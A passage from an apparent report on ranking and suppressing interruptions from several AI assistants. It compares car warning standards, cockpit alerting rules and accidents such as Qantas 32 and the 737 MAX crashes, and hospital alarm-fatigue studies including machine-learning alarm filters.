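The rules on sharing information are strict. If one agent cannot help, it can summon another, but it passes on no data, so the user has to repeat the request. Amazon's *Human Interface Design* points out that users may not know which agent to address, so they can ask any compatible agent to stop a ringing timer. That agent learns only that there is a timer it can stop, not who set it or for how long. A command given to one agent should not bypass another agent's security checks.

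Amazon's software for such devices, the *MAX Toolkit*, also keeps the agents separate. They never call each other directly, and shared managers on the device coordinate which one has focus. The writer's four assistants could be arranged similarly, with a common program controlling access to the user, so that no company has to show its messages to the others.

However, Amazon's arbitration mainly determines which agent answers when the user speaks, whereas the writer's assistants all start conversations themselves. The privacy rules would also limit an arbiter. If it can detect only that two assistants have messages waiting, it can put them in order, but it can't tell that one is asking the writer to go to the meeting and the other is asking to move it.

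### How car designers rank messages

This problem arose in cars before much was done about it on phones. A driver may get a collision warning, a route instruction and a phone call within a few seconds, from systems made by different suppliers. ISO/TS 16951, a technical specification from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO, 2004), describes a procedure for ranking such messages. ISO corrected the formulas and made editorial changes in a later edition (ISO, 2021), which it confirmed as current in 2026.

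The procedure rates each message on two scales from 0 to 3. *Criticality* is the severity of the most likely accident or malfunction if the driver misses or ignores the message. A 3 means severe or fatal injury, a 2 possible injury, a 1 damage to the vehicle only, and a 0 no injury or vehicle damage. *Urgency* is how soon the driver must act. A 3 means within three seconds, a 2 within ten seconds, a 1 within two minutes, and a 0 means the driver doesn't have to do anything.

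Campbell, Richard and colleagues (2007), in *Crash Warning System Interfaces*, a set of guidelines for the US road safety agency, explain how to turn the ratings into an order. At least five evaluators rate every message in a described driving situation. For each evaluator, the priority is

p = k_c · c + k_u · u

where c is the criticality, u is the urgency, and k_c and k_u are the weights given to them. With both weights at 1, a warning about an obstacle directly ahead at high speed scores 3 + 3 = 6, and a notice that a system has switched on scores 0. The organizers average the scores across evaluators and check that the evaluators broadly agree, for example that the standard deviation is below 1. If they don't, the panel discusses the ratings or repeats them. When two messages end up with the same score, the one with the higher criticality goes first.

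Designers must also decide how to present messages once they are ranked. Campbell and colleagues recommend delaying a second audible warning until the emergency behind the first has passed. An earlier set of guidelines proposed showing all crash warnings on the display at once and using sound only for the highest-ranked one. Campbell and colleagues found no data to support this and suspected that several visual warnings together would confuse drivers. ISO (2012) adds that drivers may confuse or ignore warnings when a car combines several warning systems, even if each has proved effective alone.

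SAE International, a standards body for vehicle engineers, published a different method, J2395, in 2002. It rates a message on its relevance to safety, its relevance to operating the vehicle, and the time available. Designers then look up the combination of ratings in a table that gives the message's place in the order, instead of adding the ratings up. They don't have to choose weights, but the table depends on the same judgments about how much time matters compared with harm.

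Experts have disagreed about how much control drivers should have over collision warnings. Campbell, Brown and colleagues (2016), in *Human Factors Design Guidance for Driver-Vehicle Interfaces*, cite one set of guidelines that would let drivers switch the warnings off to avoid false alarms, and another that would never allow it, so that drivers are still warned in a real emergency. They also describe tests in which drivers could adjust how early the warnings came. General Motors found that its drivers used the whole range of settings and tended to choose fairly early warnings. In a study of three transit bus operators, one mostly kept the sensitivity at its minimum to reduce false alarms.

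### Ranking the four requests

All four of the writer's requests score the same on the ISO scales as written. None involves injury or damage to a vehicle, so each gets a 0 for criticality. The urgency scale stops at two minutes, but the writer must leave within 15 minutes and book the flight within 20. The method still works if the scales suit the setting.

For illustration, let criticality run from 0 for no harm through 1 for an inconvenience and 2 for a substantial loss to 3 for a severe one. Let urgency be 3 if the user should act within five minutes, 2 within half an hour, 1 within the day, and 0 if no action is needed. With equal weights, one plausible set of ratings gives this order:

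| Request | Likely iPhone level | Criticality | Urgency | Priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible card fraud | Time Sensitive | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Leave for the meeting | Time Sensitive | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Cheap fare, held for 20 minutes | Time Sensitive | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Coupon question | Active | 1 | 1 | 2 |

The fraud alert comes first and the coupon question last, which seems right. But the result depends on how the evaluators understand urgency. The fraud alert has no deadline, so an evaluator who judges urgency by deadlines might rate its urgency 1. Its score would then be 4, the same as the meeting and the fare, and only its higher criticality would keep it first. If the designer had also given urgency twice the weight of criticality, the fraud alert would score 3 + 2 = 5 and the meeting and the fare would each score 2 + 4 = 6, so the writer would hear about the suspected theft third.

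### What a fixed level leaves undecided

The meeting and the fare are tied in the table, and the tie-breaking rule doesn't separate them because their criticality is also equal. On the iPhone, the fraud alert is tied with them as well. With only a few levels, enough messages will always produce ties, and a device usually has to order the tied messages by something unrelated to their importance, such as which arrived last. If the reminder appears first, the writer might leave before seeing the fare, so an arbitrary order could decide whether the writer goes to the meeting.

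A level set when a message was sent also doesn't rise as a deadline, such as the fare's, gets closer. The travel assistant could send a second, more urgent notification, but that would interrupt the user again, and on Android it would need a second channel with a higher importance. ISO has evaluators rate the same message separately for different driving situations, normally no more than four. If the car cannot detect the situation, they assume a reasonable worst case. That makes sense for brake warnings, but for assistants that know little about what the user is doing, it would raise almost every rating, because the worst case of an unanswered question is often quite bad.

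Priority levels also apply to each question separately, so ten Active questions all stay Active, even if together they are holding up enough work to justify one interruption.

Finally, a level's reliability depends on the judgment of whoever chose it. In the ISO procedure, at least five people who know about road safety rate all the messages on the same scale. On a phone, the travel company and the bank each label their own messages, and a company that wants to sell a ticket has a reason to label its fare alerts Time Sensitive. The user can override the label by turning off a permission or a channel, but usually only after some unnecessary interruptions.

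## How cockpits rank and suppress alerts

An airliner's equipment comes from many suppliers, but the aircraft's manufacturer decides how urgently each alert should interrupt the pilots. It puts all the alerts into classes, ranks them against one another, and has to show a regulator that pilots can understand them when several appear at once. It also decides which alerts to hold back during takeoff and landing.

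### Warnings, cautions and advisories

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) regulates cockpit alerts in large airliners under 14 CFR 25.1322. The first version, from 1977, prescribed colored lights. The FAA replaced it in 2010 because newer cockpits combine lights, sounds, vibration and written messages, which help pilots more than lights alone. The current text, *14 CFR 25.1322 amendment 131* (2022), classifies alerts by how soon the crew must know about a problem and how soon they must respond.

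| Class | Crew must know | Crew must respond | Color | Usual signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | Immediately | Immediately | Red | Light and sound |
| Caution | Immediately | Soon afterwards | Amber or yellow | Light and sound |
| Advisory | At the next look at the display | Perhaps later | Any except red or green | Message only |

Warnings and cautions must reach at least two senses, through light, sound or vibration. Advisories cannot be green because green usually means everything is normal.

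Apple's Time Sensitive level groups alerts that need immediate action with alerts that the user should see immediately but can act on later. It includes both the fraud alert, which the writer should act on at once, and the reminder to leave in 15 minutes, which the writer can act on after finishing a paragraph.

For most warnings, a general light and tone draw the pilots' attention to a message on a display. That takes too long in some conditions, such as when the aircraft is about to hit the ground. *Flightcrew Alerting* (2010), the FAA's guidance on meeting the rule, recommends a distinct voice or tone for each of these conditions, such as "pull up". It also recommends using fewer than ten unique tones. It advises against starting a spoken alert with "don't", as the common terrain alert "Don't sink" does, because a pilot who missed that word would hear the opposite instruction.

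### From a sensor to a checklist

Suppose a hydraulic system loses pressure and a sensor registers the drop. The alerting system first determines whether the crew needs to know. It may not raise an alert if, for example, the only fault is in one of several sensors that measure the same thing. It then assigns the alert a class, which can depend on the phase of flight, and checks whether a more urgent alert is already sounding. Finally, it turns on the light and tone and displays a short message that identifies the system, the affected part and the problem.

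The message should lead the pilots to the right checklist, which some aircraft display automatically. Pilots don't need a checklist for the most urgent warnings, because they learn the response in training.

When several alerts trigger at once, the FAA recommends playing one sound at a time. Each sound should finish before the next begins, unless waiting would keep the crew from responding in time to a more urgent alert. An interrupted alert can repeat afterward if its condition still exists.

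An alert must also disappear once the condition that triggered it has ended. Under that rule, the writer's reminder to leave would vanish as soon as the meeting moved. Pilots can clear some messages to make room for others, but they should be able to bring the cleared ones back. If the messages don't all fit on the screen, the display should show how many are hidden and how urgent they are.

### Suppression by phase of flight

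Some alerts can do more harm than good at the wrong moment. A pilot who brakes for a minor fault during the fast part of a take-off run may run off the end of the runway. The FAA therefore recommends *suppression*, which it calls inhibiting, when reacting to an alert or being distracted by it could endanger the aircraft, or when pilots do not need the information. The manufacturer has to document analyses and tests showing that delaying or blocking an alert does not reduce safety.

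Pilots can also suppress some alerts when they have information the system lacks. For example, a terrain warning system uses a database of airports. If the destination is missing from the database, the system can treat an ordinary landing as a descent into the ground. According to the FAA's *AC 25-23* (2000), guidance on installing these systems, the crew must inhibit the system for that landing.

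Pilots also silence alerts because they find them annoying, which is dangerous. AVweb's *FAA Issues Notice Warning Pilots Not To Silence TAWS Alerts* describes an FAA warning that crews who silence nuisance alerts may fly into the ground, especially if the weather worsens and they lose track of their surroundings. To make careless suppression harder, the rule requires that pilots not be able to silence a malfunctioning alert by reflex, and that the cockpit show clearly when they have silenced it.

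A similar rule for the writer might hold every alert except suspected fraud during a presentation. This would be easier to apply than a rule about difficult paragraphs, because a calendar or a shared screen may show that someone is presenting, just as an aircraft's speed, height, flaps and landing gear give a good indication of its phase of flight.

### Windshear, terrain and other aircraft

Separate systems warn pilots about windshear (a sudden change in the wind), terrain and other aircraft. The FAA's *Operational Use of Airborne Collision Avoidance Systems* (2024) describes the collision-avoidance system's two kinds of alert. A *traffic advisory* helps the pilots look for a nearby aircraft. A *resolution advisory* recommends a vertical maneuver, such as a climb, or a limit on vertical movement.

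The FAA recommends an order for 21 alerts from these and related systems. The most relevant are:

| Rank | Alert |
|---|---|
| 1 | Warning that the aircraft is already in windshear |
| 2–4 | "Pull up" warnings about terrain |
| 5 | Warning of windshear ahead |
| 7 | Caution about terrain ahead |
| 20 | Resolution advisory, such as "Climb" |
| 21 | Traffic advisory |

According to the FAA, alerts are ranked so that pilots get only one at a time and situations that call for immediate action come first. The crew of an aircraft that is already in windshear or about to hit a hillside may have only seconds to act.

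This doesn't fully explain why a resolution advisory ranks 20th, below routine altitude callouts, because pilots need to follow it quickly too. One likely reason is that two aircraft with suitable equipment can coordinate so that one climbs and the other descends, whereas avoiding the ground depends on one aircraft alone. A pilot who followed an advisory to descend near a mountain might avoid the other aircraft but hit the mountain.

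Regulators do not all use exactly the same order. The table in the European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *CS ACNS.E.TAWS.070 Failure mode* (2013) lists collision alerts after the numbered ones, without a rank. It also ranks a callout about take-off speed, classed as an advisory, above one of the terrain warnings. The classes therefore do not determine the whole order, and somebody has to compare individual alerts. Experts can do this before an aircraft flies, but the writer has to compare the fare with the meeting while both deadlines approach.

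A frequent alert may also need its own signal. The FAA's *AC 20-151C* (2017) advises against connecting collision alerts to the cockpit's general warning and caution lights, because the frequent alerts would make pilots take less notice of those lights when something else fails. By the same reasoning, a coding assistant that asks 40 questions a day should not use the same sound as the bank's alerts.

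In some older aircraft, where separate systems cannot coordinate their alerts, the FAA accepts simultaneous alerts if the pilots can still understand the words and the displays are not confusing. The writer's four assistants are in a similar position, but nobody has checked whether their simultaneous alerts are understandable. Even a complete ranking of cockpit alerts does not cover instructions from outside the cockpit, such as the controller's order that contradicted a collision alert before the 2002 collision over Überlingen.

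### Grouping alerts by cause

When an engine shuts down, the generator and hydraulic pump it drives also stop working. Separate alerts for each would be accurate, but the pilots would have to work out that the alerts had a single cause. The FAA describes an *umbrella message*, which replaces several alerts that share a cause. In this case, the pilots would see one message about the engine.

A *collector message* replaces related alerts that do not share a cause, such as separate alerts for several open doors. The FAA recommends one when a combination of faults needs a different response from the individual faults. For example, the checklist for losing two hydraulic systems differs from the checklist for losing one, so the system should suppress the two individual alerts so that pilots don't follow the wrong procedure.

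Both ideas suit the writer's assistants. Suppose the writer confirms the fraud and the bank blocks the card. The travel assistant reports that it cannot pay for the flight, and the coding assistant that a web host has declined a payment. An umbrella message would report the blocked card and list the two failed payments under it. A collector message would suit the clash between the flight and the meeting, because choosing between them is a different decision from answering either request alone.

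### Qantas Flight 32

Grouping is harder when the damage is unusual. On November 4, 2010, an Airbus A380 flying as Qantas Flight 32 was climbing through 7,000 feet after leaving Singapore when one of its four engines broke apart. Pieces of a turbine disc went through the wing, ripped open a fuel tank and cut large bundles of wiring (Lacagnina, 2013, *Uncontained Failure*).

The aircraft's central monitoring system first displayed an overheat warning for that engine. Many more messages followed, over 50 by some accounts. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* lists some, including reduced operation of two other engines, low pressure and low fluid in one hydraulic system, and pump errors in another.

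The crew flew a holding pattern near Singapore and spent about 50 minutes working through the messages and their procedures. Some messages called for moving fuel between tanks, but the crew decided against it because they were not sure the fuel system was intact. They landed safely. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's commissioner, Martin Dolan, praised their "methodical assessment" of the messages.

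An umbrella message about the engine would have identified the original failure, but the pilots would still have had to find out which pumps, valves and controls worked, and the cut wiring had affected systems far from the engine. Most designers would not have written a message for that combination in advance. An arbiter that groups requests by cause should therefore let the user open the group and check its parts, especially when the parts call for different actions.

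The crew was also larger than usual, with five pilots on board: the captain, the first officer, the second officer, a captain training to assess other pilots, and a more senior captain supervising that training (Sullivan, 2010, *Qantas Flight 32*). The aircraft also remained controllable long enough for them to work through the list. Their success is therefore weak evidence of how well two pilots would cope with the same messages, and even weaker evidence of how well one person at a desk would.

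### The Boeing 737 MAX

The pilots in two Boeing 737 MAX crashes had much less time. A Lion Air flight crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and an Ethiopian Airlines flight crashed in March 2019, killing 157. On both flights, a sensor on the captain's side misread the angle at which the wing met the air. It read about 20 degrees higher than the sensor on the other side in the first crash and about 59 degrees higher in the second.

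MCAS, part of the flight-control software, relied on one sensor. When that sensor gave a false value, MCAS repeatedly moved the tail stabilizer to push the aircraft's nose down. The false value also made the captain's control column shake, which normally warns of a stall, and triggered alerts that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides of the cockpit disagreed. The pilots had to connect these warnings and the nose-down movements with the stabilizer while pulling back on the column to keep the nose up.

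Boeing expected pilots to recognize the movement and follow the *runaway stabilizer* procedure, which includes switching off the stabilizer's electric motor. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had the same fault. They switched the motor off, turned it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off again. They carried out three checklists in all (for unreliable airspeed, disagreeing altitudes and a runaway stabilizer) and landed.

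On the flight that crashed, the software pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes. The Ethiopian crew appear to have switched the motor off, but the aircraft was still pushing nose-down. The motor appears from the recorded data to have been on again shortly before the final dive.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, examined how Boeing had assessed this danger. According to its report *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), pilots in Boeing's simulator experienced the stabilizer movement without the shaking column or the disagreement alerts. Boeing had tested how pilots responded to the movement regardless of its cause, so it left out the other effects of a faulty sensor.

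Boeing also assumed that pilots would readily recognize the movement, act immediately and follow memorized procedures. FAA guidance allowed these assumptions, and Boeing relied on them to class the hazard as "major", two levels below "catastrophic". This classification determined how strict the safety requirements were.

The NTSB concluded from preliminary information in the two investigations that the assumptions did not adequately account for the effect of several alerts at once. According to AVweb's *NTSB Addresses Unexpected Pilot Behavior, Multiple Alarms*, NTSB chairman Robert Sumwalt emphasized that the report did not analyze the pilots' actions. The FAA's 2010 guidance had recommended evaluating alerts both alone and in combination, but its guidance on hazard assessments gave no clear direction to do so.

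The NTSB compared the crashes with the loss of Air France Flight 447 in 2009, in which blocked probes made the airspeed readings unreliable. French investigators found that the crew could not quickly connect the series of failure messages with the blocked probes or with the right procedure. Two of the NTSB's seven recommendations were for tools that identify the most important action when several alerts appear, first as a design standard and then as a requirement. The NTSB also asked manufacturers to reassess hazards with all the accompanying alerts included, and asked the FAA for better ways to check assumptions about pilots.

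### Changes to the aircraft and the law

The FAA allowed the 737 MAX to fly again in November 2020, after Boeing changed the software. MCAS now compares both angle-of-attack sensors and does not operate if they disagree substantially. It responds only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always overcome it by pulling on the column. These changes mostly address the false reading and its effect on the stabilizer, and do much less to help pilots sort through several alerts from some other fault.

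Congress dealt with the alerts more directly in the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act of December 2020. The act barred the FAA from approving a new airliner design after the end of 2022 unless its alerting system distinguished warnings, cautions and advisories and helped the crew decide what to do first. The 737 MAX has no central system of that kind, because Boeing kept much of the older 737 cockpit.

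Two versions of the MAX were still awaiting approval as the deadline approached. Boeing argued that pilots who moved between versions would be safer if all of them had the same cockpit. In December 2022, Congress exempted designs whose applications predated the 2020 law, but required MAX aircraft to have an additional calculated estimate of the wing's angle to the air and a way to shut off false stall and overspeed alerts. An improved ranking can thus conflict with the benefit of familiarity. A similar tradeoff could arise if an update to the arbiter changed which of the writer's messages interrupt.

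### Why assistants are harder to certify

All these methods depend on knowing the alerts in advance. When a manufacturer adds a sound to an existing aircraft and cannot integrate the systems, the FAA asks it to fit the new alert into the existing ranking. The manufacturer may also have to demonstrate any likely combination of simultaneous alerts. The 21 alerts in the terrain guidance make 210 possible pairs, which is manageable, particularly since many cannot realistically occur together. Each alert also has a known meaning and usually a fixed wording.

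The writer can install a fifth assistant in a minute, and no manufacturer is responsible for the whole set. The assistants' messages are also open-ended, so a fixed rank for each assistant would be too coarse, just as a single Android channel for all of an assistant's questions would be. Pilots train for their alerts, but the writer may be reading a particular kind of question for the first time.

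A ranking agreed in advance could still cover kinds of consequence, as the ISO scales for cars do. But an arbiter would have to place each new message in that ranking, and it could get this wrong.

Grouping has the same weakness. Aircraft designers can trace in advance what an engine failure will disable, but an arbiter would have to infer from two messages that a blocked card explains both failed payments. If the web host declined the payment because the account was closed, the grouped message would hide a problem that unblocking the card would not fix.

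## False alarms and alarm fatigue in hospitals and control rooms

Ranking and grouping alerts works best when most of them are real. In hospitals most are false, even though the monitors are sensitive and the staff are trained to use them. This is partly due to arithmetic that also applies to the writer's assistants.

### Why a good detector is usually wrong

Suppose the banking assistant checks 10,000 payments, of which 1% are fraudulent. Its *sensitivity* is 95%, meaning it raises an alert for 95% of the fraudulent payments. Its *specificity* is also 95%, meaning it stays silent for 95% of the legitimate ones. It catches 95 of the 100 frauds but raises alerts for 495 of the 9,900 legitimate payments, so only 95 of its 590 alerts, or about 16%, are right.

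If p is the share of payments that are fraudulent, the general formula is

share of alerts that are right = (sensitivity × p) / (sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p))

The detector raises many false alerts because it checks so many legitimate payments. Perfect sensitivity would increase the share of alerts that are correct only from 16% to 17%, while a specificity of 99% would increase it to 49%. If one payment in 1,000 were fraudulent, which is probably more realistic, fewer than 2% of the original detector's alerts would be correct.

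A designer might still choose that detector. If missing a fraud is 100 times as bad as a false alert, an alert is worth sending whenever the chance of fraud exceeds about 1%. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes this as the fail-safe approach, common in almost all safety-related workplaces, in which designers set thresholds very low so that the system misses as little as possible. But this calculation leaves out the possibility that a false alert today will make the user slower to answer a true one next week.

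The ratio of false alerts to true ones gets worse with several assistants. Suppose ten assistants each raise one false alert a day, and one true emergency occurs in ten days. The user gets 101 alerts, of which 100 are false. The assistant that reported the emergency was right once in 11 alerts, and each of the others raised only one alert a day, which seems restrained. No single assistant can reduce the total much. If the banking assistant halved its false alerts, the user would still get 95 false alerts over the ten days.

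### What intensive care monitors do all day

*Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) gives the most detailed count of hospital alarms. It covers every alarm from the bedside monitors in five adult intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco, in March 2013. The units had 77 beds and treated 461 patients.

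The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms. Most were silent text messages, but 381,560 made a sound. That is 187 per occupied bed per day, or about one every eight minutes. The hospital had already limited sound to the alarms it considered clinically important.

Four nurse scientists then judged 12,671 heart rhythm alarms of six types. They looked at all seven heart tracings, along with blood pressure and oxygen readings where available, and found that 88.8% of the alarms were false. Even brushing teeth can produce a signal that resembles a dangerous rhythm.

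One patient accounted for 45% of the alarms judged. This patient's heartbeat looked faint in most of the tracings, so the monitor kept undercounting it, although one tracing was clear enough to count from. The overall figure therefore depends heavily on one person, but most alarms would still be false with that person left out. Even if all of this patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms were too.

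Many true alarms were of little use as well. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, the monitors raised 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a fast heart rhythm that can be fatal. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted 30 seconds or more, long enough for guidelines to recommend drug treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening, and five of the six patients who had them died. The monitors raised 3,861 ventricular tachycardia alarms that month, so staff had to pick out roughly one in 320.

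An alert can be useless without being false. *Systematic Review of Physiologic Monitor Alarm Characteristics and Pragmatic Interventions* (2016) covers 32 studies and counts an alarm as *actionable* if it warranted attention or treatment. The share of actionable alarms ranged from under 1% to 26% in adult intensive care, and from 20% to 36% on adult wards. The writer's assistants will have the same problem, for example when a coding assistant interrupts to ask a question it could have answered from the project's files.

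### Acting on an alarm and relying on silence

People with *alarm fatigue* respond to alerts slowly or not at all after being exposed to many that needed no action. Drew and colleagues describe a patient at a prestigious hospital whose death drew press attention in 2010. Several low-heart-rate alarms sounded before the patient's heart stopped, but nobody working on the unit that day recalled hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue contributed to the death.

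The term *cry wolf* effect is often used for two ways an unreliable alarm can change behavior, which *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) separates. *Compliance* is acting when the alarm sounds, so a writer who swipes away fraud alerts has stopped complying. *Reliance* is getting on with other work while the alarm is silent, which the writer no longer does if she opens her banking app every hour to make sure nothing is wrong.

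In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance, because people can still trust the silence of an alarm that sounds too readily. Missed events should reduce only reliance. Dixon and colleagues tested this with 32 students, who tracked a moving target with a joystick while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that happened in half of the 30-second trials. One group had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught every failure but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures.

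When the alarm sounded for a real failure, students with the perfect alarm responded in 0.41 seconds and those with one prone to false alarms in 1.69 seconds. Students with no alarm noticed the same failures in 0.91 seconds, so even when the unreliable alarm was right, students responded more slowly than they would have without it. Students whose alarm missed failures responded quickly when it did sound, but they tracked the target less well because they kept checking the gauge.

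Unexpectedly, false alarms reduced reliance too. Students with the false-alarm-prone system also tracked less accurately while it was silent, which suggests that they were watching the gauge when they didn't need to. Dixon and colleagues offer several possible explanations, including that false alarms are obvious and annoying, so people conclude that the whole system is poor without working out which kind of mistake it makes.

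That alarm was right 56% of the time, far more often than the rhythm alarms at UCSF. But the students could check the gauge in a second or two, while a nurse may have to walk to another room. Experiments with drivers have also given mixed results. *Can unreliable auditory hazard warnings help the driver?* (2026) reports that participants ignored the warnings whether reliability was high or low. It also cites simulator studies in which drivers complied about equally despite different rates of false alarms.

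Alarm fatigue is often discussed, but the evidence from real wards is limited. The systematic review found only two studies that compared nurses' exposure to alarms with how fast they responded. In one, on an adult ward, nurses took 57.6 seconds to reach the patients with the most alarms and 45.4 seconds to reach those with the fewest. In the other, nurses on a children's ward and in a children's intensive care unit responded more slowly when they had heard more non-actionable alarms in the previous two hours. Neither study could rule out that nurses with more alarms were slower because they were busier.

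A slow response to an alarm may also be sensible. CHOP Research Institute's *How Can We Improve Nurse Response Times to Bedside Alarms?* summarizes a study at Children's Hospital of Philadelphia that used 551 hours of video of 100 patients and 38 nurses. The nurses took seven minutes on average to respond to an alarm, but under one minute when the alarm was actionable. The first author, Christopher Bonafide, took this as a sign that the nurses were very good at predicting which alarms would matter.

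If so, the nurses were acting as the arbiter, using what they knew about each patient. They also responded faster when no family member was at the bedside, perhaps because a relative would have called for help. The writer has fewer such clues about an assistant installed last week. Judging alarms this way also takes attention, because somebody has to hear each one in order to discount it.

### Waiting before sounding

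The simplest remedy is to wait a few seconds and see whether the problem goes away. Unlike bounded deferral, which waits for the user, this delay allows time for the message to become unnecessary.

Delaying alarms briefly can eliminate many of them. *Evaluation of Pulse Oximetry Alarm Fatigue and the Impact of SpO2 Thresholds* (2026), a study in a Kenyan neonatal unit, recorded 98,047 blood-oxygen alarms. A 20-second delay would have silenced about half of them, because they lasted 20 seconds or less. In the UCSF cardiac unit, 91% of the alarms for a change in one part of the heart tracing lasted no more than a minute. The usual criterion for a temporary shortage of blood to the heart requires the change to last at least a minute, so waiting that long would have lost very little.

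Delaying an alarm is riskier for other conditions. Researchers used data from a randomized trial in a recovery unit, described in the systematic review, to estimate the effect of a 15-second delay, which the trial itself did not use. The delay would have removed about as many alarms as a lower oxygen limit did, but staff would have learned later about sudden, severe drops in oxygen. Hospitals that did introduce delays on their wards changed other things at the same time, so their results don't show how the delays themselves affected patients.

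It makes sense for assistants to wait briefly before reporting problems that often resolve themselves. A coding assistant, for example, could rerun a failed test before reporting it. The banking assistant should report a suspicious purchase immediately, because a thief could make another while it waits.

### Changing the limits

Hospitals can also change the reading that triggers an alarm. In the recovery-unit trial, lowering the oxygen limit from 90% to 85% reduced alarms by 61%. But 6% of patients with the lower limit had truly low oxygen for more than a minute, compared with 2% of those with the standard limit. This result, the clearest for any of these remedies, shows that some of the alarms the lower limit removed had been prompting staff to help.

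*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* (2023) estimates how many alarms slightly wider limits and a ten-second delay might remove:

| Alarm | Change of limit | Wider limit | Delay | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low oxygen | 90% to 88% | 30% | 42% | 55% |
| Low blood pressure (systolic) | 80 to 75 mmHg | 68% | 11% | 72% |
| Slow heartbeat | 40 to 35 beats a minute | 8% | 55% | 97% |

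The figures are upper bounds, since the data could not show which readings would have gone on to cross the new limit anyway. They still suggest that no single setting suits every alarm, because a delay greatly reduces alarms for a slow heartbeat but only slightly reduces those for low blood pressure.

Setting limits for each patient should be safer than loosening them for everyone, but a remedy that depends on busy people adjusting settings will often go unused. One UCSF patient had persistent atrial fibrillation, an irregular rhythm, and a heart rate that stayed around 130 to 135, when the hospital's default limit was 130. Over six days the monitor produced 15,433 high-heart-rate alarms and 15,296 alarms for the irregular rhythm, which the staff already knew about. Drew and colleagues point out that a nurse could have raised the limit to 150 and turned the rhythm alarm into a silent message,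 but nobody did, and the monitor did not prompt anyone to. Similarly, only a third of the patients with pacemakers had the monitor's pacemaker mode switched on.

The best results for patients come from a hospital that combined wider alarm limits and alarm delays with oxygen monitoring for every patient on a ward. Alarms averaged only four per patient per day. Emergency rescues fell from 3.4 to 1.2 per 1,000 discharges, and transfers to intensive care fell from 5.6 to 2.9 per 1,000 patient-days. But the hospital was also monitoring patients it had not monitored before, which may explain most of the improvement.

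### Duplicates and priorities

Many of the alarms for the patient with the irregular rhythm were also duplicates, since one condition set off two kinds of alarm, thousands of times each. Drew and colleagues recommend that monitors report atrial fibrillation only when it starts or stops. They did not test this, so its effect on patients is unknown, though nurses would probably lose little if monitors stopped repeating what they already know. Duplicates from different assistants would be harder to catch, because the travel and calendar assistants might both report a late flight, in different words and with different suggestions.

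IEC 60601-1-8, the international standard for alarms on medical equipment, gives each alarm condition high, medium or low priority according to how serious the harm could be if nobody responds and how soon it could occur. These criteria are similar to the criticality and urgency ratings for cars. Each priority has its own light and sound, such as flashing red for high and flashing yellow for medium, so that staff can recognize urgency before they know the cause. The standard does not make a detector more accurate, and a false alarm for a stopped heart still gets the most urgent signal.

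Assigning alarm levels badly can add to the noise. The manufacturer of UCSF's monitors had set accelerated ventricular rhythm to produce a silent message, but the hospital raised it to a warning with two beeps. It became the most frequent of the six alarm types the nurses judged, with 4,361 alarms in the month. About 95% were false, and guidelines recommend no treatment even when the rhythm is real. Restoring the factory setting would have silenced a third of the alarms in the sample.

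Another hospital's cardiac unit cut audible alarms by 89% by reassigning alarm levels and widening alarm limits, with no increase in adverse events, according to the systematic review. The result is encouraging, but it comes from a before-and-after comparison on one unit, and serious events are so rare that a small increase could easily go unnoticed.

### Filters that learn from past alarms

Recent filters use machine learning to distinguish true alarms from false ones. Two filters from September 2026 used the same public collection of about 5,000 ventricular tachycardia alarms from three US hospitals. 29% of the alarms were true.

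*Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU* (Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu, 2026) describes a neural network trained on the ten seconds before each alarm. During training, the network also had to reconstruct the patient's blood pressure wave using a simple model of the arteries. A loose electrode can make the heart tracing look like a dangerous rhythm, but it does not change blood flow, so this extra task discouraged the network from mistaking electrical noise for a heartbeat.

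The network recognized 95.8% of the true alarms, and 74.2% of the alarms it accepted were true. Out of 1,000 alarms like those in the collection, it would remove roughly 610 of the 710 false ones and about 12 of the 290 true ones. Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which true alarms are removed. Most true alarms of this kind at UCSF were too brief to treat, but the collection's labels don't distinguish those from the few that precede a death.

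*Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (Syed and Yasaei, 2026) describes a filter that keeps an alarm, suppresses it, or defers the decision when the classification is uncertain. The filter is designed so that, with 95% confidence, no more than 5% of the alarms it suppresses are genuine. On the standard test, it suppressed 74.8% of the false alarms and 1.5% of the genuine ones.

The guarantee is weaker than it may sound, because it limits only the share of suppressed alarms that are genuine. Out of 1,000 alarms, the filter would suppress about 531 false ones, and the 5% limit would also let it suppress up to 28 genuine ones, almost a tenth of all the genuine alarms. The filter did much better than that in the test. The guarantee also assumes that alarms are independent, but alarms from the same patient are not. When Syed and Yasaei repeated the analysis with separate data for calibration, their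 original procedure could certify the filter in only one of 15 runs, and a revised procedure could in eight.

Both studies ran their filters on recordings, so neither could measure what happened to patients. *Artificial intelligence in pediatric arrhythmias* (2026) reports that filters for newborns have cut false slow-heartbeat alarms by about 36% while keeping over 99% of the true ones, but it finds no prospective evidence that such filtering reduces deaths, brain injury or time in intensive care. For adults, *Artificial Intelligence in Intensive Care* (2026) reports limited evidence that AI monitoring improves patients' outcomes.

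The available data also limit what a filter can learn. As of 2025, no public dataset recorded whether an alarm had led to treatment, according to *Developing a Scalable Annotation Method for Large Datasets*. Researchers can therefore train a filter to recognize false alarms more easily than they can train it to recognize real alarms that need no treatment. An arbiter for assistants might have an advantage, since software can often record whether the user acted on a message. It would still need another way to learn about the messages it suppressed, because the user could not have acted on those.

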